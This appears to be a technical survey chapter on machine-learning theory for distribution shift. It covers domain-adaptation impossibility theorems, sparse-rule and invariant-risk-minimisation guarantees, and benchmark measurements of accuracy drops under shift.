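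The proof requires both rules to be possible, so knowledge that excludes one of them can make a guarantee possible again. According to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), guarantees need either overlap between the input distributions or a labelling rule of known form. For example, if we know that the output is a linear function of a single number, two exact training points determine that function everywhere.

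Knowing that the true rule belongs to a small class does not guarantee that a learner can recover it from limited training data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, study a learner that is given the correct label of every input in a finite region and has to recover the rule for an infinite set of inputs. The region grows in stages, for example from all sums of one-digit numbers to all sums of two-digit numbers, and so on. They prove that if the class has more than two rules, no fixed number of stages is enough to recover the rule for every order in which the inputs might arrive.

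Three rules are enough to show why. With only two possible labels, at least two of the rules agree on any given input. There are infinitely many inputs but only three pairs of rules, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If those inputs come first, the learner cannot tell that pair apart after any fixed number of stages.

For a finite class and a known order, some number of stages is always enough. A guarantee that a model trained on short sums will handle long ones therefore applies only to that order, not to other ways of dividing the inputs into training and deployment. The theorem uses a strict standard, under which a learner fails if it gets a single input wrong. However, Yang, Li and colleagues note that allowing some error does not by itself remove the difficulty.

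### Removing one assumption at a time

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three common assumptions for a learner that has labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs:

- The input distributions are similar, meaning that the discrepancy is small.
- One model in the class does well on both distributions, meaning that λ is small.
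- The rule linking input to label stays the same (covariate shift).

The first two assumptions are sufficient together. With enough data, a learner can find a model whose training risk is at most about λ, and the discrepancy bound then limits its deployment risk to about disc(P, Q) + 2λ. The paper shows that covariate shift cannot replace either assumption.

The following example drops the assumption that λ is small. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and each model in the class outputs 1 below some threshold and 0 otherwise. Training inputs are drawn uniformly from the odd numbers and deployment inputs uniformly from the even numbers. Any two models disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, where the counts of odd and even numbers differ by at most one, so the discrepancy is 0.2 percentage points. A longer range of numbers makes it as small as we like.

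The training data contain only odd numbers, and the deployment data contain only even numbers. Every odd number has the label 0. There are two possible rules for the even numbers: either all have the label 0 or all have the label 1. Covariate shift holds under both rules because no number occurs in both training and deployment. The training data are the same under both rules, and any model's deployment risks under the two rules add up to 100%. The theorem states that for every learner and sample size, one of the two rules gives a deployment risk of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

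To remove the assumption of similar inputs, keep the threshold models but let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 100.

| Inputs | Share of training | Share of deployment | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 85 | 85% | 0% | 1 |
| 85 to 95 | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| 95 to 100 | 5% | 100% | 1 |

The deployment labels are either all 1, like those of the neighbouring training inputs, or all 0. To preserve covariate shift, the proof again uses a fine grid above 95, with training inputs on the odd points and deployment inputs on the even points. The discrepancy is about 95 points. λ is 10 points if the deployment labels are all 1 and 5 points if they are all 0, and narrowing the top two bands makes both values of λ as small as we like. The learner again cannot tell the two cases apart, and the theorem again gives a risk of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

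### When reweighting helps and when it harms

In the same pair of problems, a learner using ordinary training chooses the threshold 85, which gets only the top band wrong and so has a training risk of 5%. Reweighting the training data to resemble deployment puts nearly all the weight on the top band, where the training labels are 1, so the learner chooses a model that outputs 1 there.

| True deployment labels | Deployment risk, ordinary training | Deployment risk, reweighted training |
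|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 100% | 0% |
| All 0 | 0% | 100% |

The learner cannot determine from its data which row applies. Ignoring the unlabelled inputs is no safer than using them, because ordinary training fails completely in the first row.

This is consistent with the importance-weighting formula, which is exact under covariate shift when the training data cover the deployment inputs. Here they do not, because the even points never occur in training. The weights match the two distributions only over intervals, and the labels can differ between neighbouring points within an interval. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that giving each missing input a tiny training probability would formally provide coverage without removing the problem. A sample of realistic size would still almost never contain those inputs.

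The example also shows why covariate shift is a weak assumption on its own. It requires only that the same rule label each input in training and deployment. When there are far more possible inputs than examples, hardly any input appears in both samples, so almost any labels are consistent with the assumption.

These theorems apply only to guarantees that cover every problem satisfying the remaining assumptions. A particular problem can have a large discrepancy and still be easy, as the red-pixel problem is for a learner that ignores the pixel. Other assumptions can also replace the ones removed. For example, covariate shift with known, bounded weights is enough to estimate deployment risk, but developers usually have to estimate the weights.

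### A hard problem with bounded weights

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows how much data domain adaptation can require even when conditions look very favourable. Suppose there are N possible inputs, split arbitrarily into two halves, one labelled 1 and the other labelled 0. Training inputs are drawn uniformly from all N. Deployment inputs are drawn uniformly from just one of the halves, so they all have the same label.

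The labelling rule is the same in training and deployment, and no density ratio exceeds 2. The class contains only two models, "always 1" and "always 0", and the learner knows that one of them is perfect in deployment. The discrepancy between the two distributions is zero, as it always is for this class. A single labelled deployment case would be enough to identify the perfect model.

Without one, the learner has to find an input that appears in both its labelled training sample and its unlabelled deployment sample. Until it finds such an input, the data contain no information about which half deployment uses. This is a version of the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share one of 365 birthdays. The number of examples needed to make a shared input likely therefore grows with the square root of N.

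Urner gives a full proof in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (2013). If the tolerated error and the tolerated probability of failure sum to at most 1/4, the two samples together must contain at least about √(0.69N) inputs, where N is the number of possible inputs. For a trillion possible inputs, that is about 830,000. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, it is about 10¹¹⁸, although most of those images would look like noise and never occur in practice.

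If the learner knew the weights exactly, a few labelled training cases would be enough, because only inputs from the deployment half have a positive weight. The limit of 2 on the weights does not help, because the learner doesn't know which inputs have a weight of 2 and which have 0. Urner concludes that estimating the density ratio input by input can require prohibitively large samples.

The class contains a perfect model for deployment but not for training, where both models err on half of the inputs, so λ is 50 points. The problem would be much easier if the class instead contained a perfect model for training. The largest-weight bound gives R_Q(f) ≤ 2 × R_P(f), so a learner could then make deployment risk small by making training risk small. Ben-David (2012) draws the same contrast in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, noting that the learner needs no deployment data when the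 class contains a perfect model for training.

Requiring the rule to be smooth limits the problem but does not remove it. Suppose inputs lie in a d-dimensional unit cube and the label can change by at most L per unit of distance. Points on a grid with spacing 1/L can still have any combination of labels, so (L + 1)^d replaces N. With L = 9 and d = 20, the learner needs about 8.3 billion examples.

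### What unlabelled deployment data can repair

Most of these examples can be unlabelled. With s labelled training inputs and t unlabelled deployment inputs, the expected number of coincidences in the problem above is st/N. For a trillion possible inputs, 1,000 labels and a billion unlabelled inputs give one coincidence on average. Ben-David and Urner prove that, in some settings, the number of labels required depends on the VC dimension in the usual way, given enough unlabelled data.

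*A survey on domain adaptation theory* describes their algorithm, which divides the input space into small boxes, discards every training case in a box that contains no deployment input, and fits a model from the class to the remaining cases. The guarantee assumes that labels do not change within a short distance of any deployment input, that some model in the class makes no errors in deployment, and that training inputs are not too rare in the boxes where deployment inputs fall. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the input dimension, and so does the amount of unlabelled data needed.

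Unlabelled data can be indispensable, as a simple one-dimensional version of the survey's example shows. The inputs −1, 0 and 1 have the labels 1, 0 and 1, and the learner must return a model with a single boundary between its two answers, so the model gets at least one input wrong. The three inputs are equally common in training. In deployment, half the cases are at 0 and the other half are either all at −1 or all at 1, and the learner can't tell which without seeing inputs from deployment.

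Without deployment data, the learner cannot know which of −1 and 1 it can get wrong without raising its deployment risk. However many labelled training cases it has, in at least one of the two situations its deployment risk is 50% or more with probability at least one half. A few unlabelled deployment inputs solve the problem completely, because they show which of the two points occurs in deployment.

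In that example, the training data already contain the correct label for every input, and the learner lacks only how often each input occurs, which it can estimate from unlabelled data. In the earlier example, the learner cannot infer the labels of the even numbers from unlabelled data, even if it knows the deployment distribution of inputs exactly.

### Why λ cannot be checked without deployment labels

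In the example with odd and even numbers, λ is zero if the even numbers are labelled 0. If they are labelled 1, λ is 100 points, because no threshold model does well on both distributions. The labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs are the same in both cases, so no procedure can estimate λ from them.

The 2006 paper by Ben-David and colleagues contrasts learning across two distributions with ordinary learning from one. With one distribution, if every model in a class of limited VC dimension is far from the true rule, then every model has a high error rate on a large enough sample, so the developer can see that the class is inadequate and try another. With two distributions, some model in the class can match the true rule on all the training inputs even though every model in the class is far from it on the deployment inputs.

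Training data can therefore show that λ is large but never that it is small. λ is at least as large as the lowest training risk in the class, so if the best model gets 20% of training cases wrong, λ is at least 20 points. If the best model makes no training errors, λ could be anything from 0 to 100 points. Labelled deployment cases can show that λ is small, because it is enough to find one model with low risk on both distributions.

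### Are these only worst cases?

Labels that depend on whether a number is odd or even are artificial. Ben-David and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2006, writing that they believed such examples do not occur in realistic problems if the hypothesis class is rich enough, because the true rule is usually about as simple in deployment as in training. Pagnoni and colleagues likewise argue that some hard problems do not show that domain adaptation fails in general, though they acknowledge that even a bounded shift could increase the data required by orders of magnitude.

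This is a good reason to expect adaptation to work often, and it does. However, this reasoning assumes that the true rule is about as simple in deployment as in training. That is an assumption about deployment labels, and whether it holds depends on which features count as basic, as the "grue" example showed.

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, analyse average risk across possible problems instead of worst-case risk. Each problem consists of a training distribution, a deployment distribution and a labelling rule. They assume covariate shift and a known probability distribution over problems, so rare problems have little effect on the average. The best learner uses its data to update these probabilities and gives each deployment input its most probable label. Its expected risk is the average probability that this label is wrong.

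Suppose that every deployment photograph has a yellow pixel and that, before seeing any data, we give a 99% probability to the rule that ignores the pixel and 1% to the XOR rule. The best learner ignores the pixel and has an expected risk of 1%. If we instead give each rule a probability of 50%, the best learner's expected risk is 50%, as in the worst case. Training photographs with red pixels cannot change these probabilities, because both rules predict the same labels for them.

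Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on any learner's risk, which depends on how uncertain the deployment labels remain once the learner has seen its data. With two labels, the bound is U²/4 + e², where U is the average remaining uncertainty in bits and e is the best learner's risk. In the 50–50 case, U is 1 and e is 0.5, so the bound is 50%. In the 99–1 case, the bound is about 0.2%, below the best learner's risk of 1%. More training data can reduce the bound only if they help to distinguish between rules that disagree in deployment.

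The average-case analysis is therefore more realistic when its assumed probabilities are realistic, but the 1% figure comes entirely from those probabilities. Aaronson and colleagues cite the 2010 theorems as showing that some relationship between training and deployment has to be assumed. The theorems show that any guarantee about deployment risk depends on an assumption that the training data cannot confirm, whether about λ, the smoothness of the rule or the probabilities of different problems. This includes guarantees based on bounded weights, which help only under covariate shift, because checking for covariate shift requires deployment labels. The theorems do not imply that a given model will fail.

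## Bounds from what the correct rule depends on

A guarantee about deployment risk can also rest on an assumption about which input features determine the label. If the correct rule and the learned model both use only a few features, the model's risk stays the same however much the remaining features change. Aaronson and colleagues formalise this idea in a theorem.

### A theorem for sparse rules

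Suppose every input has F features. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of them. In a small example based on Goodman's "grue" puzzle, each stone has two features, the time t and a number e that is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The rule that emeralds are green and sapphires blue uses only e, so it is 1-sparse. The rule that emeralds are grue and sapphires bleen also uses t, because its answers switch in 2030, so a learner that considers only 1-sparse rules cannot return it.

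Let c be the correct rule, the same in training and deployment, and assume that it is k-sparse. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules available on any fixed set of k features. If the number of training examples satisfies

n ≥ C × ( (d + k log F) / ε ) × log( 1/(δε) )

for a certain constant C, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse model f in the class that makes no mistakes on the sample has a deployment risk of at most ε. This holds for every deployment distribution Q that matches P on the features that c or f uses. To match, those features must have the same joint distribution under P and Q.

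The proof is short. The model f makes a mistake exactly when f(x) differs from c(x), and whether this happens depends only on the features that f or c uses. Those features have the same joint distribution in training and deployment, so R_Q(f) = R_P(f) and the shift term is zero. The sample bound of Blumer and colleagues then limits R_P(f). The bound includes the term k log F because the relevant features are unknown and there are at most F^k ways to choose them. With k = 5 and natural logarithms, this term is about 35 for a thousand features and 69 for a million.

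The theorem applies even when P and Q share no inputs. For example, it covers a model that ignores the red pixel, even though the discrepancy in that case is at its maximum.

### Why the learned model's features count too

A model can fail in deployment even when the training and deployment distributions match on the features the correct rule uses. In the red-pixel example, let x₁ be the animal and x₂ the pixel's colour. The distribution of x₁ stays the same, but the model x₁ XOR x₂ fails in deployment. The theorem excludes this case because the model uses x₂, whose distribution changes.

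The learner doesn't have to know which features c uses. The guarantee covers all models that fit the sample, but each has its own set of safe deployment distributions. With k = 1, the learner cannot return the XOR model, but a small k also makes it more likely that the correct rule is outside the class.

The match can be approximate. If the ε-weight ratio, calculated on the relevant features only, is at least r, the theorem still holds with rε in place of ε in the sample size. For example, suppose that every set of relevant feature values with a deployment probability of at least ε is at most twice as likely in deployment as in training. Then r can be set to 0.5, and the learner needs a little over twice as many examples.

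### Noisy labels and rotated features

For noisy labels, or a class without a perfect rule, Aaronson and colleagues prove a weaker bound. Let opt be the lowest training risk of any k-sparse model, and let λ be the joint error as before. If f has the lowest error rate on the sample, then

R_Q(f) ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε

with a number of examples that grows in proportion to 1/(rε)². The ratio r now concerns the features used by f or by the best joint model. When those features match exactly, r is 1. The proof then follows the route of Ben-David and colleagues' discrepancy bound, but the discrepancy disappears because f and the best joint model disagree equally often under P and Q. The joint error λ remains.

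Whether a rule is sparse also depends on how the input is represented. A rule based on the average brightness of a photograph depends on every pixel, but only through one weighted sum. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to subspace juntas, rules of the form g(Wx), where the matrix W reduces the input to k weighted sums. The distributions must then match on the sums that the model and the correct rule use, but can differ arbitrarily in all other directions.

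This version needs much more data. The data needed for the search grows with the logarithm of F for sparse rules, but in proportion to F for subspaces, even when k is 1 and g is a simple threshold. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, F is about 150,000 if each pixel value is a feature. The choice of g must also be restricted, because the class can have an infinite VC dimension even with a single fixed g, such as a square wave that alternates between 0 and 1. The VC dimension is finite if g is built from a fixed number of polynomial thresholds.

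The subspace theorem still holds when the feature axes are rotated, so it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. It does still depend on the choice between "green" and Goodman's "grue", because no rotation turns one into the other. Aaronson and colleagues address this by assuming that information about the world arrives through distinguished features, such as separate visual and auditory channels.

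### Checking the condition

A user can check half of the matching condition without labels, because they know which features the model uses and can compare the joint distribution of those features in training and deployment. This is practical only for a few features, since ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations and twenty have about a million.

The other half concerns the features that the correct rule uses, which the user doesn't know. If the learner returns x₁ in the XOR example, the user can tell from unlabelled deployment data that x₂ has changed, but not whether the correct rule depends on it. Judging that takes knowledge of the subject, such as the fact that changing a pixel's colour doesn't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. The theorem narrows the question to whether the label could depend on any of the features that have changed.

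The theorem applies to a learner that considers only k-sparse models. Ordinary network training imposes no such limit, so the theorem does not establish whether trained networks prefer sparse rules. The first layer of a network often mixes all of its inputs, and Aaronson and colleagues leave open the problem of finding algorithms that recover the relevant subspace.

For their test on real data, they trained a linear classifier on 2024 census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and tested it in Texas. They imposed sparsity by penalising the total size of the coefficients, which set many of them to exactly zero. Weakening the penalty let the model use more of the 711 available columns. The accuracies below weight the two income groups equally.

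| Columns used (average) | Accuracy, new Californians | Accuracy, Texans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.2% | 83.3% | 0.9 |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% | 0.7 |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% | 2.3 |
| 701 | 87.7% | 79.0% | 8.7 |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% | 10.3 |

Accuracy on new Californians hardly changes beyond 102 columns, while accuracy in Texas falls by almost 10 points. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Between the last two rows, the model gains only about one column and loses another 1.7 points in Texas, so the size of the coefficients probably matters as well as the number of features. Some columns stand for categories that occur only in California and are therefore zero for every Texan, which may add to the drop. Aaronson and colleagues also compared the features' distributions one at a time, whereas the theorem concerns their joint distribution. They describe the result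 as an association.

### A stable feature and a shortcut

The difference between single and joint distributions matters in a two-feature problem from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) by Kamath, Tangella and colleagues. Each image has a shape and a colour, and each suggests one of two equally common labels. The shape suggests the correct label 75% of the time in every environment. The colour is a shortcut that suggests the correct label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in another, but only 10% in deployment, where the correlation has reversed. For a given label, shape and colour vary independently.

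| Predictor | Error, environment 1 | Error, environment 2 | Error in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Follow the colour | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both environments produces a model that predicts from colour. When shape and colour disagree, colour is right 65% of the time, so using it gives the lowest training risk, 15%. The shift term is 75 points for this model and zero for one that predicts from shape.

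A preference for sparse rules doesn't help, because colour is the better single feature in training. Only the joint distribution of shape and colour changes between training and deployment. They agree on 67.5% of training images and 30% of deployment images. Comparing the features one at a time doesn't reveal the danger, because each shape and each colour makes up half of the images in both settings. The noisy-label bound takes the joint change into account, but with opt at 15%, λ at 50% and r at 0.46, it comes to 140%, which is vacuous.

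Two methods from earlier sections also choose colour. Group DRO minimises the higher of the two training environments' error rates, which is 20% for a classifier that uses colour and 25% for one that uses shape. Domain-adversarial training favours features that have the same distribution in every environment, and colour is one of them.

The training data do contain a clue about which feature to trust. An image whose colour suggests label 1 has that label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, whereas shape is equally reliable in both. A learner that discards features whose reliability varies between environments would keep only shape. It would be 10 points less accurate than a learner that uses colour if deployment resembles training, and more accurate only if colour suggests the wrong label in more than a quarter of deployment cases.

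### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a training method on this clue in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Their motivating example is a classifier that learns to identify cows by green pastures and then fails to recognise cows on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand in pastures and 90% in another's, the difference indicates that the link between cows and grass is not stable.

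The method, known as IRM, divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a predictor w, which turns those features into an answer. It solves

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best possible predictor from Φ(x) in each training environment e separately

For common losses, the condition means that the average label for a given value of the features is the same in every environment. The shape meets this condition, but the colour does not. The pair also fails, because when shape and colour disagree, the colour is right 75% of the time in environment 1 and 57% in environment 2. A constant representation meets the condition too but predicts nothing, so minimising the risk selects the shape.

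The argument for expecting such a model to work in new environments is causal. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a quantity Y that equals its cause X₁ plus noise, and a variable X₂ that equals Y plus noise. The variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Regression on both variables gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Regression on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both. If an intervention later sets X₂ to a million, any model that puts weight on X₂ makes enormous errors, while the model that uses only X₁ is unaffected.

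They generalise this to all interventions that keep the causal graph free of cycles, leave the average of Y for given values of its direct causes unchanged, and keep the noise within a finite range. Across all the resulting environments, a predictor is invariant if and only if it uses just the direct causes of Y, and this predictor also has the lowest worst-case risk.

That equivalence holds only if the environments include every such intervention. With fewer environments, an invariant feature need not be a cause of the label. In the two-feature problem, for example, the data look the same whether the shape determines the label with 25% noise or the label determines the shape. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* by Fokoué (2026) presents a theorem stating that guarantees across all environments require causal features. However, its proof treats any feature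 with an unchanging relation to the label as causal, so the result follows largely from the definition.

### How many environments are enough

A learner can check invariance only across its training environments, but it needs invariance in deployment. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in training guarantees invariance in deployment if there are at least d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the representation (the number of independent features it keeps). With 100 dimensions and a rank of 10, the theorem requires 100 environments. They report that two were often enough in their experiments.

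In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found the exact threshold for the number of environments IRM needs in a related model. Each case has some invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way in every environment, and some environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. Both kinds follow normal distributions around a mean that depends on the label, and the learner sees a linear mixture of them. Even with unlimited data from each environment, IRM's optimal solution uses the invariant features alone if and only if there are more environments than environmental features.

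This follows from counting equations and unknowns. A weighted sum of environmental features passes the invariance test if its mean (for label 1) divided by the variance is the same in every training environment, which gives one equation per environment. With ten hospitals and 50 environmental features, there are ten equations in 50 unknown weights, which have solutions as long as the hospitals' means are linearly independent. Each such sum carries information about the label, so adding it to the model lowers training risk, and IRM selects the model that includes it. An eleventh hospital adds an equation that the sum need not satisfy. With 51 hospitals, no such sum passes, apart from special cases.

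For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly passes the penalised version of the test however many training environments there are, unless these cover the space of possible environments. They draw a ball around the typical values of the environmental features for each training environment. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside these balls and behaves like an ordinarily trained model outside them. With 100 environmental features, the balls can miss only about 4 training cases in a million and still be small enough that nearly all deployment cases from a sufficiently distant environment fall outside them. If the correlations in that environment are also reversed strongly enough, the error rate exceeds about 97%.

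This is another pair of models that training data can barely distinguish, like those in the impossibility theorems. The construction shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on IRM's objective, but not that a real training run would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the environments did cover the space, they would expect ordinary training to do as well as IRM.

### When two environments suffice

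Kamath and colleagues point out that this construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the model memorise where each one lies. In the shape-and-colour problem, every environment contains the same four combinations, so memorising them does not help. Kamath and colleagues prove that any two different environments in this problem are enough for the exact form of IRM to find all the invariant predictors.

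They also give a more general condition. Suppose there are finitely many inputs and labels, and the environments depend on a parameter, such as how often the colour is misleading. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter, meaning that their values on any short stretch determine them everywhere, then almost any two environments are enough to determine which predictors are invariant across all of them. Continuity alone is not enough. In one of their examples the parameter runs from 0 to 1, and even training on every environment below 1/4 does not determine which predictors stay invariant above 1/4.

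Invariance doesn't always identify the safest model either. Kamath and colleagues describe a problem with two invariant predictors. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the other's loss ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50. If the second predictor's loss is near the low end of that range in every training environment, IRM picks it, even though its worst-case loss is higher.

The exact form of IRM is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical substitute. The representation now produces the final answer itself, and the method minimises

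Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + b × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

where b sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero when multiplying all the outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the risk in that environment. This is a weaker test than the original one, and models that are not invariant can pass it.

Kamath and colleagues give an example in which the shape misleads 10% of the time, while the colour misleads 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in deployment. The models output a number between −1 and 1, and the loss is half the squared difference between the output and the label.

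| Method | Loss, environment 1 | Loss, environment 2 | Loss in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM (shape only) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM, very large b | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version relies on the colour even more than ordinary training does. Its model passes the scaling test in every environment of this family, including the reversed one, so adding environments doesn't rule it out. It also has a lower loss than the shape-based model when the colour misleads in fewer than about 28% of cases. All three models give the same yes-or-no answers and err on 10% of cases in deployment, so the harm comes from how confident they are.

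Sampling error is a further problem, because in finite samples no feature is exactly equally reliable in every environment. Kamath and colleagues considered a shape that misleads 25% of the time and changed the reliabilities in three environments by at most half a percentage point. Applied strictly, the scaling test then ruled out every model except the one that always outputs zero. A moderate penalty tolerates such noise, but there is no established way to choose b.

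### Different causes need different invariances

IRM requires the relationship between features and labels to be the same in every environment. In the earlier disease example, suppose a learner trains on one environment from before the disease spread and one from after. IRM would exclude cough, even though it is a useful symptom, because a person with a cough is more likely to be ill after the spread.

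| Feature | Same distribution among cases with a given label? | Same labels for a given value? | Same distribution overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour | No | No | Yes |
| Cough | Yes | No | No |

IRM enforces the condition in the middle column and domain-adversarial training enforces the one on the right, so both reject the cough. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) matches the three conditions to three causal structures. The condition on the left suits labels that cause the features, as a disease causes symptoms. The paper's method measures how badly a representation violates each condition and puts most weight on the one it violates least, while also minimising prediction error.

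With enough data, the method provably identifies the right structure, provided that one of the three structures generated the data and that every statistical independence in the data follows from that structure. With n cases per environment, the probability of a wrong choice is at most 6 exp(−nη²/(2048κ⁴)), where κ is a constant of the dependence measure and η is the smallest violation that a wrong condition leaves in any accurate model. If κ is 1 and η is 0.1, the bound requires about 980,000 cases per environment to guarantee a 95% chance of a correct choice. In simulations with data from the three structures, the method chose correctly in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 cases in total.

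For deployment risk, Behnam and Wang give the bound

R_Q(f) ≤ (highest empirical risk in any training environment) + L × D + (estimation error)

where L limits how fast the predictor's output can change with the learned features. The causal distance D compares deployment with the most similar training environment and takes the largest change in any of the mechanisms that generate the data. The estimation error shrinks with more data but includes a term for any remaining violation of the invariance condition.

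Since D covers every mechanism, it also counts changes that don't affect the model. In the shape-and-colour problem, the colour misleads 20% of the time in the training environment closer to deployment and 90% of the time in deployment. The bound therefore adds a large penalty even for a model that uses only the shape and whose error rate stays at 25%. The discrepancy has a similar weakness, which the sparsity theorem avoids by comparing only the features in use. Calculating D also requires knowing how labels arise in deployment, which takes deployment labels or causal knowledge.

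Behnam and Wang offer a check that a developer can run before training. It tests whether the environments differ in their inputs, in the inputs that go with each label, and in the labels that go with each input. It compares the measured differences with those that appear after randomly shuffling the environment labels. If the environments don't differ in one of these respects, the data cannot test the corresponding condition, and if they don't differ in any, the fallback is ordinary training. A developer with data from ten hospitals can use the check to learn whether the hospitals vary enough to reveal a shortcut, but not whether an eleventh will differ from them in the same respects.

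## What benchmarks show about the size of the shift term

A researcher who has labels from both distributions can measure the shift term directly, without assuming anything about λ, density ratios or causes. Benchmarks for distribution shift do this for many models.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

Recht and colleagues tried to make the shift as small as possible when they built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten kinds of object. They took new images from the same sources as the old ones and repeated the original labelling procedures. The new test sets contain 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

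| Model | Accuracy, original test set | Accuracy, new test set | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

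Every model lost accuracy on the new images, and the models stayed in almost the same order. Recht and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the change in distribution rather than to the adaptivity gap from years of tuning against the original images. If tuning explained the losses, the newest models, which came after the most tuning, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the original test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

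A small change in how images were selected had a large effect on the loss. The ImageNet results above come from a version that matches how often paid annotators picked the original images, and its average loss was 11.8 points. The loss fell to 3.2 points in a version that included only images picked by at least 70% of annotators. In a version made of the most often picked images, accuracy rose by 2.1 points. All three versions contain correctly labelled images from the same pool, but the shift term differs by up to about 14 points between them.

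### Shifts from real applications

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that arise in applications, such as moving to a new hospital or a new set of wildlife cameras. The table shows results on five of them for models trained in the ordinary way.

| Task | What is new in deployment | Comparison score | Deployment score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images (Camelyon17) | Another hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
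| Animal species (iWildCam) | Other cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Land use from satellites (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Code completion (Py150) | Other code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

(The scores are accuracies, except for iWildCam, which uses a measure that gives rare species the same weight as common ones.)

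For tumours, animals and code, the comparison score is the same model's score on new cases from the training distribution, so the gap estimates the shift term. For land use, the comparison score is the deployment score of a second model, trained partly on deployment data. Koh and colleagues prefer this second comparison where they have enough data, because deployment cases can be harder even for a model trained on similar cases. Wheat plants, for example, are harder to count where they grow more densely. In the worked example, if no model could make fewer than 30% errors on group B and 2% on group A, the shift term would still be 14 points but the second gap would be zero. The second gap measures only the part of the increase in errors that better training data could prevent, whereas the shift term measures the whole increase.

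Koh and colleagues chose these datasets because the drops were large. They left out several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including a change of location in object recognition for self-driving cars. The ten gaps therefore show that large shift terms occur in practice, but not how common they are.

### Accuracy on the line

The orderly pattern in the ImageNet results turned out to be widespread. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted distribution against its accuracy on the training distribution.

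Before fitting a line, they applied the probit transform Φ⁻¹ to both accuracies. It converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. An ordinary straight line cannot hold over the whole range, because accuracy stops at 0% and 100%. The fitted relation is

Φ⁻¹(deployment accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the training distribution) + b

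A line through Recht and colleagues' figures for just two models, AlexNet and the best ImageNet network, has a = 0.94 and b = −0.31. It predicts 66.7% accuracy for ResNet-152 on the new images, and the measured accuracy is 67.0%. For a model built on Fisher vectors, a technique that predates deep networks, it predicts 25.3%, and the measured accuracy is 24.1%.

Miller and colleagues measure the fit of such lines by R², the share of the variation in transformed deployment accuracy that the line accounts for.

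| Training distribution | Deployment distribution | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A second re-collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

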